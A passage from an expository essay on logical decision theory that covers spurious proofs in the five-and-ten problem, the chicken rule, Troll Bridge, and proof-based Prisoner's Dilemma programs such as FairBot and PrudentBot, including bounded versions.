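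1. Suppose PA proves P. Then the agent's search succeeds, so A() = 5.
2. By the universe's code, U() = 5. The part of P about taking the $5 is therefore true.
3. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so the part of P about taking the $10 is true as well.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA has now proved □P → P.
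5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The search therefore succeeds and the agent takes the $5. The same happens with a limited search if the limit is high enough, but the proof uses Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem instead of the original.

PA has not proved anything false. It also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the universe's code, and the two implications about taking the $10 are compatible, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P "spurious". They call the general problem spurious counterfactuals, and it also affects agents that don't use proofs. Searching longer doesn't help this agent, because it only makes finding the proof more certain.

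The agent's mistake is to treat "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about *f*(10). The implication is true because this agent does not take the $10, whereas *f*(10) is what agents get when they do take it. Even though the payoff here depends only on the action, the agent goes wrong because it reasons about what follows from a fact about itself.

### Why the $5 wins

The same argument with 5 and 10 swapped would seem to prove that the agent takes the $10. A reader raised this objection in the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), and Demski answered that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code. A() takes the $5 if a certain proof exists, and the $10 only if it doesn't. To derive "A() = 10", PA would have to prove that a search through its own proofs fails, which it cannot do without proving its own consistency.

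One could remove the default and let the agent act on whichever proof it finds first, for or against the $5. Its choice then depends on the order of the search. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, because the universe is so simple that the ordinary proof is very short.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how easily this fails. Its universe returns 5 for one action and 10 for anything else, and its agent accepts any valid proof that some action is best, supplied by a separate proof searcher. By Löb's theorem, a searcher that looks for a proof in favour of the worse action will find a spurious one. If the branch that returns 10 also contains a long calculation, the ordinary proof has to go through it, but the spurious proof can ignore it because that proof implies the branch never runs. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short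 proofs may then lead the agent to choose the worse action. If the long branch returns 0 instead of 10, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly when such an agent fails. His agent has a halting oracle. For each action, it tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first *u* for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get *u*". It then takes the action with the highest kept utility. In this universe, utility depends only on the action, and PA can prove what utility each action yields.

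For each action, the agent keeps either the true utility or the one it tries first. If PA proves both a wrong utility and the true one, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action, and so it proves every utility, including the one the agent tries first. In the five-and-ten problem, ignoring ties, the agent therefore takes the $5 exactly when the utility it tries first for the $10 is less than both 5 and the utility it tries first for the $5.

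Suppose the agent starts its search from a utility of 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent keeps those utilities and so does not take the $10. PA can verify this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument depends on the agent's knowledge of its own search order, because the agent must know both that a proof exists and that it would find that proof before a proof of some other utility.

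### Presetting one choice

One proposal avoids the problem by giving the agent different sentences to prove. The universe takes the agent as an argument, and the agent evaluates modified copies of itself, each with one choice already made. An operator called CounterfactuallyDoing makes the copies:

```
def CounterfactuallyDoing(prior_agent, preset_situation, choice):
    def new_agent(self, situation):
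        if situation == preset_situation:
            return choice
        return prior_agent(new_agent, situation)
    return new_agent

def A(self, situation):
    search for a proof of
        "U(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, situation, 5)) = x, and
         U(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, situation, 10)) = y"
        with x > y
    if the search finds one:
        return 5
    return 10

def U(actor):
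    if actor(actor, only_situation) == 10:
        return 10
    if actor(actor, only_situation) == 5:
        return 5
```

The two copies are A₅ and A₁₀. When U receives A₁₀, U calls that copy in the only situation there is. That situation matches the preset, so A₁₀ returns 10 before any of A's own code runs, and U(A₁₀) = 10. By the same steps, U(A₅) = 5. Tracing the code gives a proof of both equations in PA. A sentence with *x* > *y* would contradict them, so the search fails and A takes the $10.

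The false proof no longer works. Let P′ be "U(A₅) = 5, and U(A₁₀) = 0". A proof of P′ would still make A return 5, but A₁₀ returns 10 whatever A does, so A's choice can't make P′ true as it did P. PA refutes P′. If PA also proved □P′ → P′, it would prove that P′ has no proof, and hence that PA is consistent. So PA does not prove □P′ → P′, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P′. The search order no longer matters either, because 5 and 10 are the only values PA can prove.

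The `self` parameter matters when there is more than one choice. The proposal's author describes a game in which the agent makes two choices and wins a prize only if they match. Suppose two fives win 5, two tens win 10, and a mismatch wins nothing. A copy whose opening choice is preset to 10 deliberates about the other choice as an agent whose opening choice is 10, so it picks 10 again. The code above therefore wins 10.

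The author expects any reasonable proof search to produce sensible behaviour in this game, but that is too optimistic if the search has no limit. Suppose an agent picks 10 if it finds a proof that 10 is better, and otherwise picks 5. To evaluate an opening 5, it has to prove that the copy will then also pick 5. The copy does so only because its own search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. The agent therefore never finds a value for the opening 5, so it defaults to 5 and gets a prize of 5. Presetting a choice removes self-reference from that choice but not from the remaining ones.

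### Comparison with causal decision theory

A commenter replied that this is basically causal decision theory, because presetting a choice is a causal intervention on it. If so, the method might fail on the problems for which proof-based agents were invented, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver cannot tell which of two identical-looking exits he has reached. The author answered that the aim was more modest, which was to find a formalism that gets even very simple decisions right when they involve proofs about oneself.

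The two methods agree in the five-and-ten problem but can differ when U calls its argument more than once. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent it receives, a preset copy makes the same choice when the predictor runs it and at the boxes. The agent therefore takes one box, whereas causal decision theory changes only the choice at the boxes and takes both.

If the predictor runs A2(), a separate program that provably agrees with the agent, the operator has no effect on the prediction. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, like an agent that looks only for literal copies of its own code. The commenter is right about this case, because CounterfactuallyDoing tracks the agent's influence only where the universe's code uses the parameter, which is the bias Nesov warned about.

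Others had considered similar methods and set them aside for this reason. Benson-Tilsen remarks that where utility depends only on the action, searching for proofs about other policies instead of the agent's own action would give correct values. He kept the implications about the agent itself because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise their copies by deduction. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov considered replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the proof system cannot analyse, but concluded that anyone who can find every instance of the agent in the world to replace it has already solved the problem. Demski and Garrabrant likewise observe that before we can try different agents in a problem, we must divide the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, which is most of the work.

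### When a preset agent earns what the real one earns

Suppose U takes the agent as a parameter. Let Aₐ be the copy of agent A preset to take action *a*. A finds the *a* with the highest U(Aₐ) and takes it. But it earns U(A), because A is the program passed to U. Its estimate is correct exactly when U(A) = U(Aₐ) for the action it chose.

A and Aₐ take the same action, so they always get the same utility in an extensional problem. There U(Aₐ) is *f*(*a*), and an agent that can prove these values gets as much utility as any agent could. Many environments that predict the agent guarantee equal utility only when behaviour is *provably* equal, so in those environments PA must also be able to prove that A takes *a*.

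That can fail even with the code above. In a modified universe, taking the $5 still pays 5, but taking the $10 pays 10 only if PA proves that the agent takes it, and otherwise pays nothing. A₅ and A₁₀ earn 5 and 10 as before. A searches for a proof that the $5 is better, finds none, and takes the $10. PA cannot prove that this search fails, so it cannot prove that A takes the $10, and A earns nothing. If A had been written to take the $10 on finding a proof that the $10 is better, PA could have verified that the search succeeds, and A would have earned $10. Both versions evaluate the same preset copies and make the same choice.

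The proposal's author identified a different failure. In this case, an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that cooperates only if its own cooperation makes the agent cooperate. A copy of the agent preset to cooperate would do so anyway, so the program defects against it. With the payoffs used earlier, that copy gets 0 and a copy preset to defect gets 1. The real agent therefore defects and gets 1, although it might have got 2 by deliberating and then choosing to cooperate.

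The author says the result is sensitive to details. For instance, PrudentBot checks whether its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the preset covers every game, the copy cooperates with everyone and fails this check. If the preset covers only the game against PrudentBot, the copy still deliberates about other opponents, so it passes and PrudentBot cooperates with it.

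To deal with such cases, the author assumes that programs that read an agent's source code should not distinguish a choice fixed in advance from one reached by live deliberation. The author thinks this is acceptable because an agent cannot tell whether someone is simulating it or asking it for a real decision, and because a program that refuses to cooperate with committed cooperators gives nobody a reason to commit. The author would prefer a program that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and defects against everyone else.

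These reasons don't make the assumption safe to rely on. Another program may be able to read more in an agent's code than the agent can tell about its own situation. The point about incentives applies to whoever designs the opponents, and doesn't help an agent whose opponent already makes the distinction. The author concedes that the assumption is restrictive and that an alien predictor might not satisfy it.

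### Acting against any proof of one's own action

An older remedy keeps the implications about the agent itself and prevents the agent from knowing what it will do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility *u* such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get *u*".
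3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The opening step is called the "chicken rule" because the agent plays chicken with the universe. Nesov first stated it as advice: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity."

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the true value of each bill from the universe's code. Suppose PA also proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing". Combined with the true value of the $10 bill, this would let PA prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take the $10 because of the chicken rule, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists. The agent finds only the true values and takes the $10.

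An agent can follow the chicken rule implicitly by searching in the right order. Benson-Tilsen shows that, whatever utility the universe gives each action, the only search orders guaranteed to find the best action for his class of agents are those that start from the highest possible utility for every action. If PA then proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest utility for that action. Taking it would make PA's theorem false. Any other action the agent took would need to have the same recorded utility, which the agent would actually receive because PA is sound. Modal updateless decision theory also searches from the best outcome down.

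The safeguard works only when an agent evaluates its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the best-first procedure to advise another agent, a program that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it reports that Med is the best action. Nothing contradicts the report, because the program does not act on it. CounterfactuallyDoing would evaluate the actions correctly, because it would run a copy preset to each action and read off 3, 2 and 1.

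Benson-Tilsen's other reservations are that an agent with the chicken rule deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and that it's unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Garrabrant adds, in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post, that the rule was designed for a system that contains every consequence of its theorems. A theorem prover without this property might produce "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever producing "I take the $5". The rule would miss this, and the Löbian argument could still work.

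### Exploration, and a twin who does the same

The problem also arises when an agent reasons with probabilities. An agent that is certain not to take the $10 assigns that action probability zero, so the expected utility of taking it becomes 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the expected utility is defined but not necessarily sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always goes left and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous, and goes left.

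The agent could instead take each action with some small probability. But then it learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action reliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may do the applicant no harm, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think a one-off is worth punishing. An applicant disposed to steal would not get the job, even though the action is the same, because the interviewer responds to the procedure behind it.

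The forum user Gurkenglas suggested exploration with an *infinitesimal* probability ε, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The agent now chooses among mixtures of the two bills, and it looks for a proof that its utility is a particular linear function of the mixture. Suppose it found a proof of the spurious function, on which the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. It would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect a utility of 5 − 5ε, but it would actually get 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. The spurious function would therefore be false even when the agent acted on it, so proving it can't make it true.

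Garrabrant replied with a case in which two agents with the same source code each face the five-and-ten problem, and a checker gives both of them nothing if they choose differently. Let *p* be the weight an agent puts on the $10. Because the twins provably do the same thing, the agent can prove that its utility is 5 + 5*p*. By Löb's theorem, it may also be able to prove that its twin takes the $5, which would make its utility 5 − 5*p*. Gurkenglas had not specified what to do with two conflicting functions. If the agent falls back on the $5, so does the twin, and this completes the Löbian argument. Gurkenglas's suggestion protected the agent from proofs about its own action, but not from the same proof about its twin, which is part of its environment.

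Gurkenglas answered that each twin explores independently, so neither can prove that they match. They match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and if both favour the $10, they each expect almost exactly 10. That is correct, but it assumes that the twin also favours the $10. If the twin almost always takes the $5, an exploratory $10 almost always produces a mismatch and pays nothing, so exploring makes whichever action the twins already favour look better.

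More generally, Garrabrant argued that giving an agent private random bits, and guaranteeing that nothing else in the world depends on them, amounts to a causal intervention, so the agent ends up with causal decision theory. He also questioned the linear function. Suppose the agent plays a coin-matching game against a predictor that knows the agent's probability *p* of heads, but not the result, and always picks the side the agent is less likely to pick. The agent wins with probability *p* when *p* is at most one half and 1 − *p* when it is higher, which is not linear in *p*.

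### Troll Bridge

A problem due to Sam Eisenstat undermines the chicken rule. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. In the pure logic version, crossing gives a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if PA is inconsistent, and staying gives 0. The agent searches PA proofs, starting with the best outcome and considering crossing first, and stays if it finds nothing.

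Let P be "if I cross, I get −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. "If I stay, I get 0" is provable from the universe's code, so the search stops before it gets to −10. The agent must therefore have crossed because PA proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Together with P, that proves that the agent does not cross. Then "if I cross, I get 10" is provable too, so the agent's very first search succeeds. PA can verify this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
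4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent stays and gets 0, while a constant agent that crosses gets 10. Staying is understandable, since PA cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would have exploded, which is strange, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

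One reader thought the reasoning was sane, and argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can prove. The post's author replied that a chess player who judges a move by assuming that only a mad player would make it may avoid good moves, which look mad only because the player avoids them. The author said the player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it would be mad.

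CounterfactuallyDoing implements this advice. A copy preset to cross gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, and PA cannot settle which. The Löbian argument for −10 would now require PA to prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which it does not. The agent therefore has no value for crossing, which seems right for an agent that relies on PA alone. If the agent also takes the consistency of PA as an axiom, it can prove that crossing yields 10. Modal updateless decision theory with that axiom also crosses, though the troll can respond by checking the stronger system for consistency.

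A probabilistic version makes the mistake worse. The agent gives probability zero to anything that can be disproved. By the chicken rule, it takes any action it gives probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Crossing had the lower expected utility, so the agent can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

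The agent doesn't weigh the danger, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10. *Troll Bridge* extends the argument to agents that explore at random, with a troll that also punishes exploratory crossings. One kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, then stop permanently once it finds the Löbian proof.

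Spurious proofs can lead proof-based agents to take the $5 unless they use the chicken rule or something like it, but agents that use it are certain that a bridge will explode when it probably would not. *Troll Bridge* allows that the problem may be too hard, in which case one would accept this weakness and keep the rule.

### A different choice made by different code

Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes two ways to avoid logically impossible suppositions. In one, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only implications the agent can use while it is uncertain of its choice. This is close to what proof-based agents already do, and it has the same problem with spurious proofs.

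Taylor later modelled this approach in linear logic, where using a premise consumes it. A starting state can turn into "finished, with $5" or "finished, with $10", but the agent cannot use it twice. The agent learns what its source code returns only by acting. If someone assured it beforehand that its code returns "five", it could plan to take the $10, derive a contradiction, and from that derive any payoff. An agent that maximises its guaranteed payoff would then take the $10, so the assurance would have been false. Taylor notes that this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution.

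One reader doubted that linear logic added anything and suspected that it could do harm, because an agent that could use a fact about its program's output only once could not apply that fact to both a predictor and its own choice. Taylor's model avoids this by exempting such facts from the restriction. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* gives another reason for scepticism. It argues that spurious counterfactuals arise only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, so it should not be hard to invent formalisms that avoid them. That seems right for the five-and-ten problem, where a few lines of CounterfactuallyDoing are enough, but it is harder to avoid spurious proofs while still recognising A2() as a copy.

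Taylor's other approach is policy-dependent source code. When an agent that has read its own code asks what would have happened had it acted differently, it should suppose that it would have read different code. It then doesn't have to imagine a program returning something other than what it does return. A proof that "this code takes the $5" no longer implies anything absurd about taking the $10, since an agent that took the $10 would have had different code. Taylor concludes that the chicken rule is unnecessary.

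Demski objected that the most plausible world in which the agent has different code may be very different from the real one. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between left, which has always paid $10, and right, which pays $5. To evaluate right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Some of these programs might contain an exception, such as "go right if you have done so at most one time in ten", and a few of the strange worlds that produce such programs might have very high payoffs. The agent might then go right about one time in ten to resemble a program from one of those worlds, and earn $5 less each time than if it had gone left. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program known to maximise money returns the wrong answer with its code unchanged.

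CounterfactuallyDoing can be seen as the version of this idea that changes the code as little as possible. When a reader suggested supposing a program that differs from the original only in its output in the one situation, Taylor agreed that this was a form of policy-dependent source code. This approach keeps the rest of the world as it is, so the agent has no reason to imagine rich and unfamiliar worlds. But it doesn't explain how the modified program came to exist, and if something caused the agent, different code should have had a different cause. Taylor also observed that inserting a special case into the source code is one of the "stupid" ways to produce a choice, and that a troll could punish it. Such a troll would give the modified program less utility than a deliberating agent that crosses the same bridge.

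## Programs that read each other before they choose

Trolls that inspect an agent's reasoning are inventions for testing decision theories. In a game, the program that inspects the agent may be another player with its own payoff at stake, and each player is then part of the other's environment. The standard case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two programs play once, after each receives the other's source code. The payoffs are the ones used earlier, with the row player's listed first:

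| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting adds 1 whatever the opponent does, so players who choose only an action both defect and get 1.

Any fixed opponent is an environment that assigns a utility to each program it might face. If the opponent ignores source code, that utility depends only on the program's action. For example, a cooperator gets 2 and a defector gets 3 against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, while a cooperator gets 0 and a defector gets 1 against DefectBot, which always defects. An opponent that reads source code may respond differently to different programs, so a program that cooperates can earn a higher utility than one that defects.

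### Cooperating only with copies

The idea of exchanging source code is older than the work on proof-based agents. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Ken Binmore, who suggested in the 1980s that players modelled as computer programs could swap code numbers before a game, though he considered cooperation irrational. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each then described CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

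In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a choice of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because each gets 2, and a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium too, so exchanging source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

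Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to (restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1.

The proof uses programs that compare texts. Like CliqueBot, they treat provably equal agents differently, and adding one comment can break the equilibrium. One could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on it.

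### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. Below, X(Y) is the action X takes against Y, and C and D stand for cooperating and defecting.

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is trivial. It defects against DefectBot because PA is sound and so does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. For the same reason, no opponent can get 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*.

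When FairBot faces itself, both copies cooperate. Let *c* be the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C". FairBot's code gives □*c* → *c*, which PA can verify, so PA proves *c* by Löb's theorem. Both searches therefore succeed, and each copy gets 2. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. Many people first expect a different outcome, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit, which suggests that both searches fail and both copies defect. Critch reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and that all of them, like him, got it wrong at first.

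The copies do not need to have the same text. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", where the two programs are separate implementations:

1. From their code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves A ∧ B, it proves each part, so □(A ∧ B) implies □A and □B.
3. Combining these, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

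The proof systems can differ as well. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using PA+1. But the first FairBot's unsound system leaves it open to exploitation by a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, which would defect against it and get 3.

The same argument can't show that two FairBots defect, because FairBot defects only when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that its own searches fail. Swapping the two actions in FairBot's code reverses the result. The bounded version of this swapped program is CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If two copies of CUPOD have a high enough limit on proof length, both find such a proof, so both defect and get 1. Although CUPOD cooperates by default, two copies of it do worse than two FairBots, which defect by default.

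As an environment, FairBot is the earlier problem that rewards an agent if PA proves that the agent acts. Two agents that provably take the same action against FairBot therefore get the same payoff.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which adds a check:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C" and
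       PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    return D
```

CooperateBot fails the added check, since it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 3.

FairBot passes this test. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails and that FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so against FairBot, PrudentBot's rule reduces to "cooperate if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with me". The argument for two FairBots then shows that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other.

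PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If the added check used PA instead, PrudentBot would fail it and defect against itself.

The table gives the payoff of the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
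| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five opponents, but no program does best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects only against that program. Barasz and colleagues give two less arbitrary examples. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates and PA+K is consistent. The consistency condition makes its cooperation hard to prove, and for large enough K, WaitFairBot never achieves mutual cooperation with a modal agent that defects against DefectBot.

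### Provably equal actions, unequal payoffs

PA proves that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, and therefore that they take the same action against it. But FairBot gets 2 and CooperateBot gets 0.

This seems to contradict the substitution argument, by which provably equal agents earn the same in every modal problem. PrudentBot is a modal agent, so it can't be separating the two by the wording of their code. The explanation is in its formula. Let *p* be "X cooperates with PrudentBot" and *q* be "X cooperates with DefectBot". PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if

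□*p* ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬*q*).

| X | *p* | *q* | PrudentBot's action | X's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | true, provable in PA | false | cooperates | 2 |
| CooperateBot | true, provable in PA | true | defects | 0 |

The substitution argument allows replacing *p* or *q* with a provably equivalent sentence. Replacing FairBot with CooperateBot does this for *p*, but it changes *q* from false to true. In the earlier modal problems, the environment could refer only to the formulas for a single choice, so provable equality in that choice was enough. In this game, a program has a policy that gives an action for every opponent, and PrudentBot's response depends on two of those actions. X never plays against DefectBot, but what it would do in that match affects what it earns, much as an agent's response to a full box affected its earnings when both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent.

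If PA proves that two programs act alike against both PrudentBot and DefectBot, the programs get the same payoff from PrudentBot. The substitution argument therefore still holds, provided the comparison covers every situation the environment refers to.

To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, a modal agent must refer to some match other than its own. Suppose Y is a modal agent whose formula mentions only the opponent's action against Y, and PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with Y. It proves that CooperateBot cooperates with Y too. The only sentence in Y's formula is therefore provable for both opponents, so by substitution Y treats them alike and cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

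Barasz and colleagues state more generally that if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. A difference in how two agents act in one match can therefore affect their payoffs in another match where they act alike. This is why it mattered whether CounterfactuallyDoing preset an agent's choice in one match or in all of them.

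### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues question whether FairBot's willingness to cooperate with CooperateBot is a virtue, because it is too easy to think of CooperateBot as a trusting person. They imagine someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a larger outbreak, but it did not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot and "cooperating" with it means going out and infecting one's friends, which nobody feels obliged to do. The case would be different, they add, if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

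The main argument on the other side is that designers who know they will face PrudentBot won't submit CooperateBot, because it would get 0. PrudentBot can therefore gain its extra point only from constant cooperators that nobody chose with PrudentBot in mind.

PrudentBot's policy of exploiting CooperateBot may also lose it utility. A designer who switches from CooperateBot to FairBot still gives PrudentBot 2. But a designer who can't write a program that passes PrudentBot's check, or whose program would need a proof that no opponent could find, may fall back on DefectBot, and then both players get 1. Against FairBot, that designer could have submitted the one-line CooperateBot, and both would have got 2. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 from each constant cooperator that would be there anyway and loses 1 for each designer it drives to DefectBot. Exploiting constant cooperators makes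 sense when they are viruses or abandoned software, but less sense when people can read PrudentBot before deciding what to submit.

Constant cooperators also affect other players, because defectors can exploit them. Suppose a fraction *c* of a population is CooperateBot and the rest is FairBot. Every program gets 2. A new DefectBot averages 3*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*, which is more than 2 if CooperateBot makes up over half the population. A new PrudentBot averages 2 + *c*, so it spreads while CooperateBot declines, which removes the programs that DefectBot could exploit.

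FairBot may be enough to keep defectors out, though. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and a bounded FairBot but not PrudentBot. Programs with above-average payoffs grew more common. In their version, the payoff was 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector, and the other payoffs were unchanged. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. The bounded FairBot survived in all of them, and CooperateBot survived in 962. These results assume one answer to an unsettled question about proof length, which determines the outcomes of two pairings. Under the opposite answer, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

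### When the search for proofs must stop

FairBot needs an oracle, because it searches infinitely many proofs. Critch's FairBot*ₖ* searches only proofs of at most *k* characters. Two copies defect if *k* is too small for them to complete any proof, but they cooperate if *k* is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length.

Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let □*ₖ*X mean that X has a proof of at most *k* characters. In the form needed here, the theorem says that if PA proves

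for every *k*, □*ₖp*(*k*) → *p*(*k*),

then there is a threshold beyond which PA proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* with a single proof. Take *p*(*k*) to be "FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with itself". The premise follows from the code, since FairBot*ₖ* cooperates if it finds such a proof. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the characters needed to write *k*, roughly the logarithm of *k*. For large *k* the result fits within *k* characters, so each copy finds it.

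Critch extends this to any two "fair" programs, which cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the opponent does. Their code and limits on proof length may differ, as long as both limits are large enough. This requires some assumptions about the proof system, including that it can check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the efficiency assumption with a proof, for one system, that the resources needed for checking grow no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. They verified their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using about 159,000 lines of code, mostly written by language models.

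Checking by computer is useful here because intuition is unreliable. Critch and colleagues had described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and gave an example in which it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. If DIMCID defects, the implication is true because its premise is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore yields the proof that makes it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem, it does defect. This is the same mistake that led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5.

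When the bounded FairBot plays CUPOD, FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. Swapping C and D turns each program into the other and, in the system of Duclaux and colleagues, turns every proof into another proof of the same length. By symmetry, the two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

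PrudentBot is harder to adapt to bounded proof searches. Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, but Critch and colleagues are unsure that existing results cover every modal agent. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot that uses the same limit *k* for both of its searches. For large *k* it defects against CooperateBot, but what it does against FairBot*ₖ* depends on an open problem. To cooperate, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot*ₖ* defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot*ₖ*'s search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within about *k* characters.

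If the proof needed for PrudentBot's added check fits within the search limit, PrudentBot and FairBot*ₖ* cooperate, and the contrast with CooperateBot is the same as before. If the proof doesn't fit, both defect and FairBot*ₖ* gets 1. Giving the added check a much larger limit than the other search might help, because a complete record of FairBot*ₖ*'s failed search would then fit.

### Running the opponent instead

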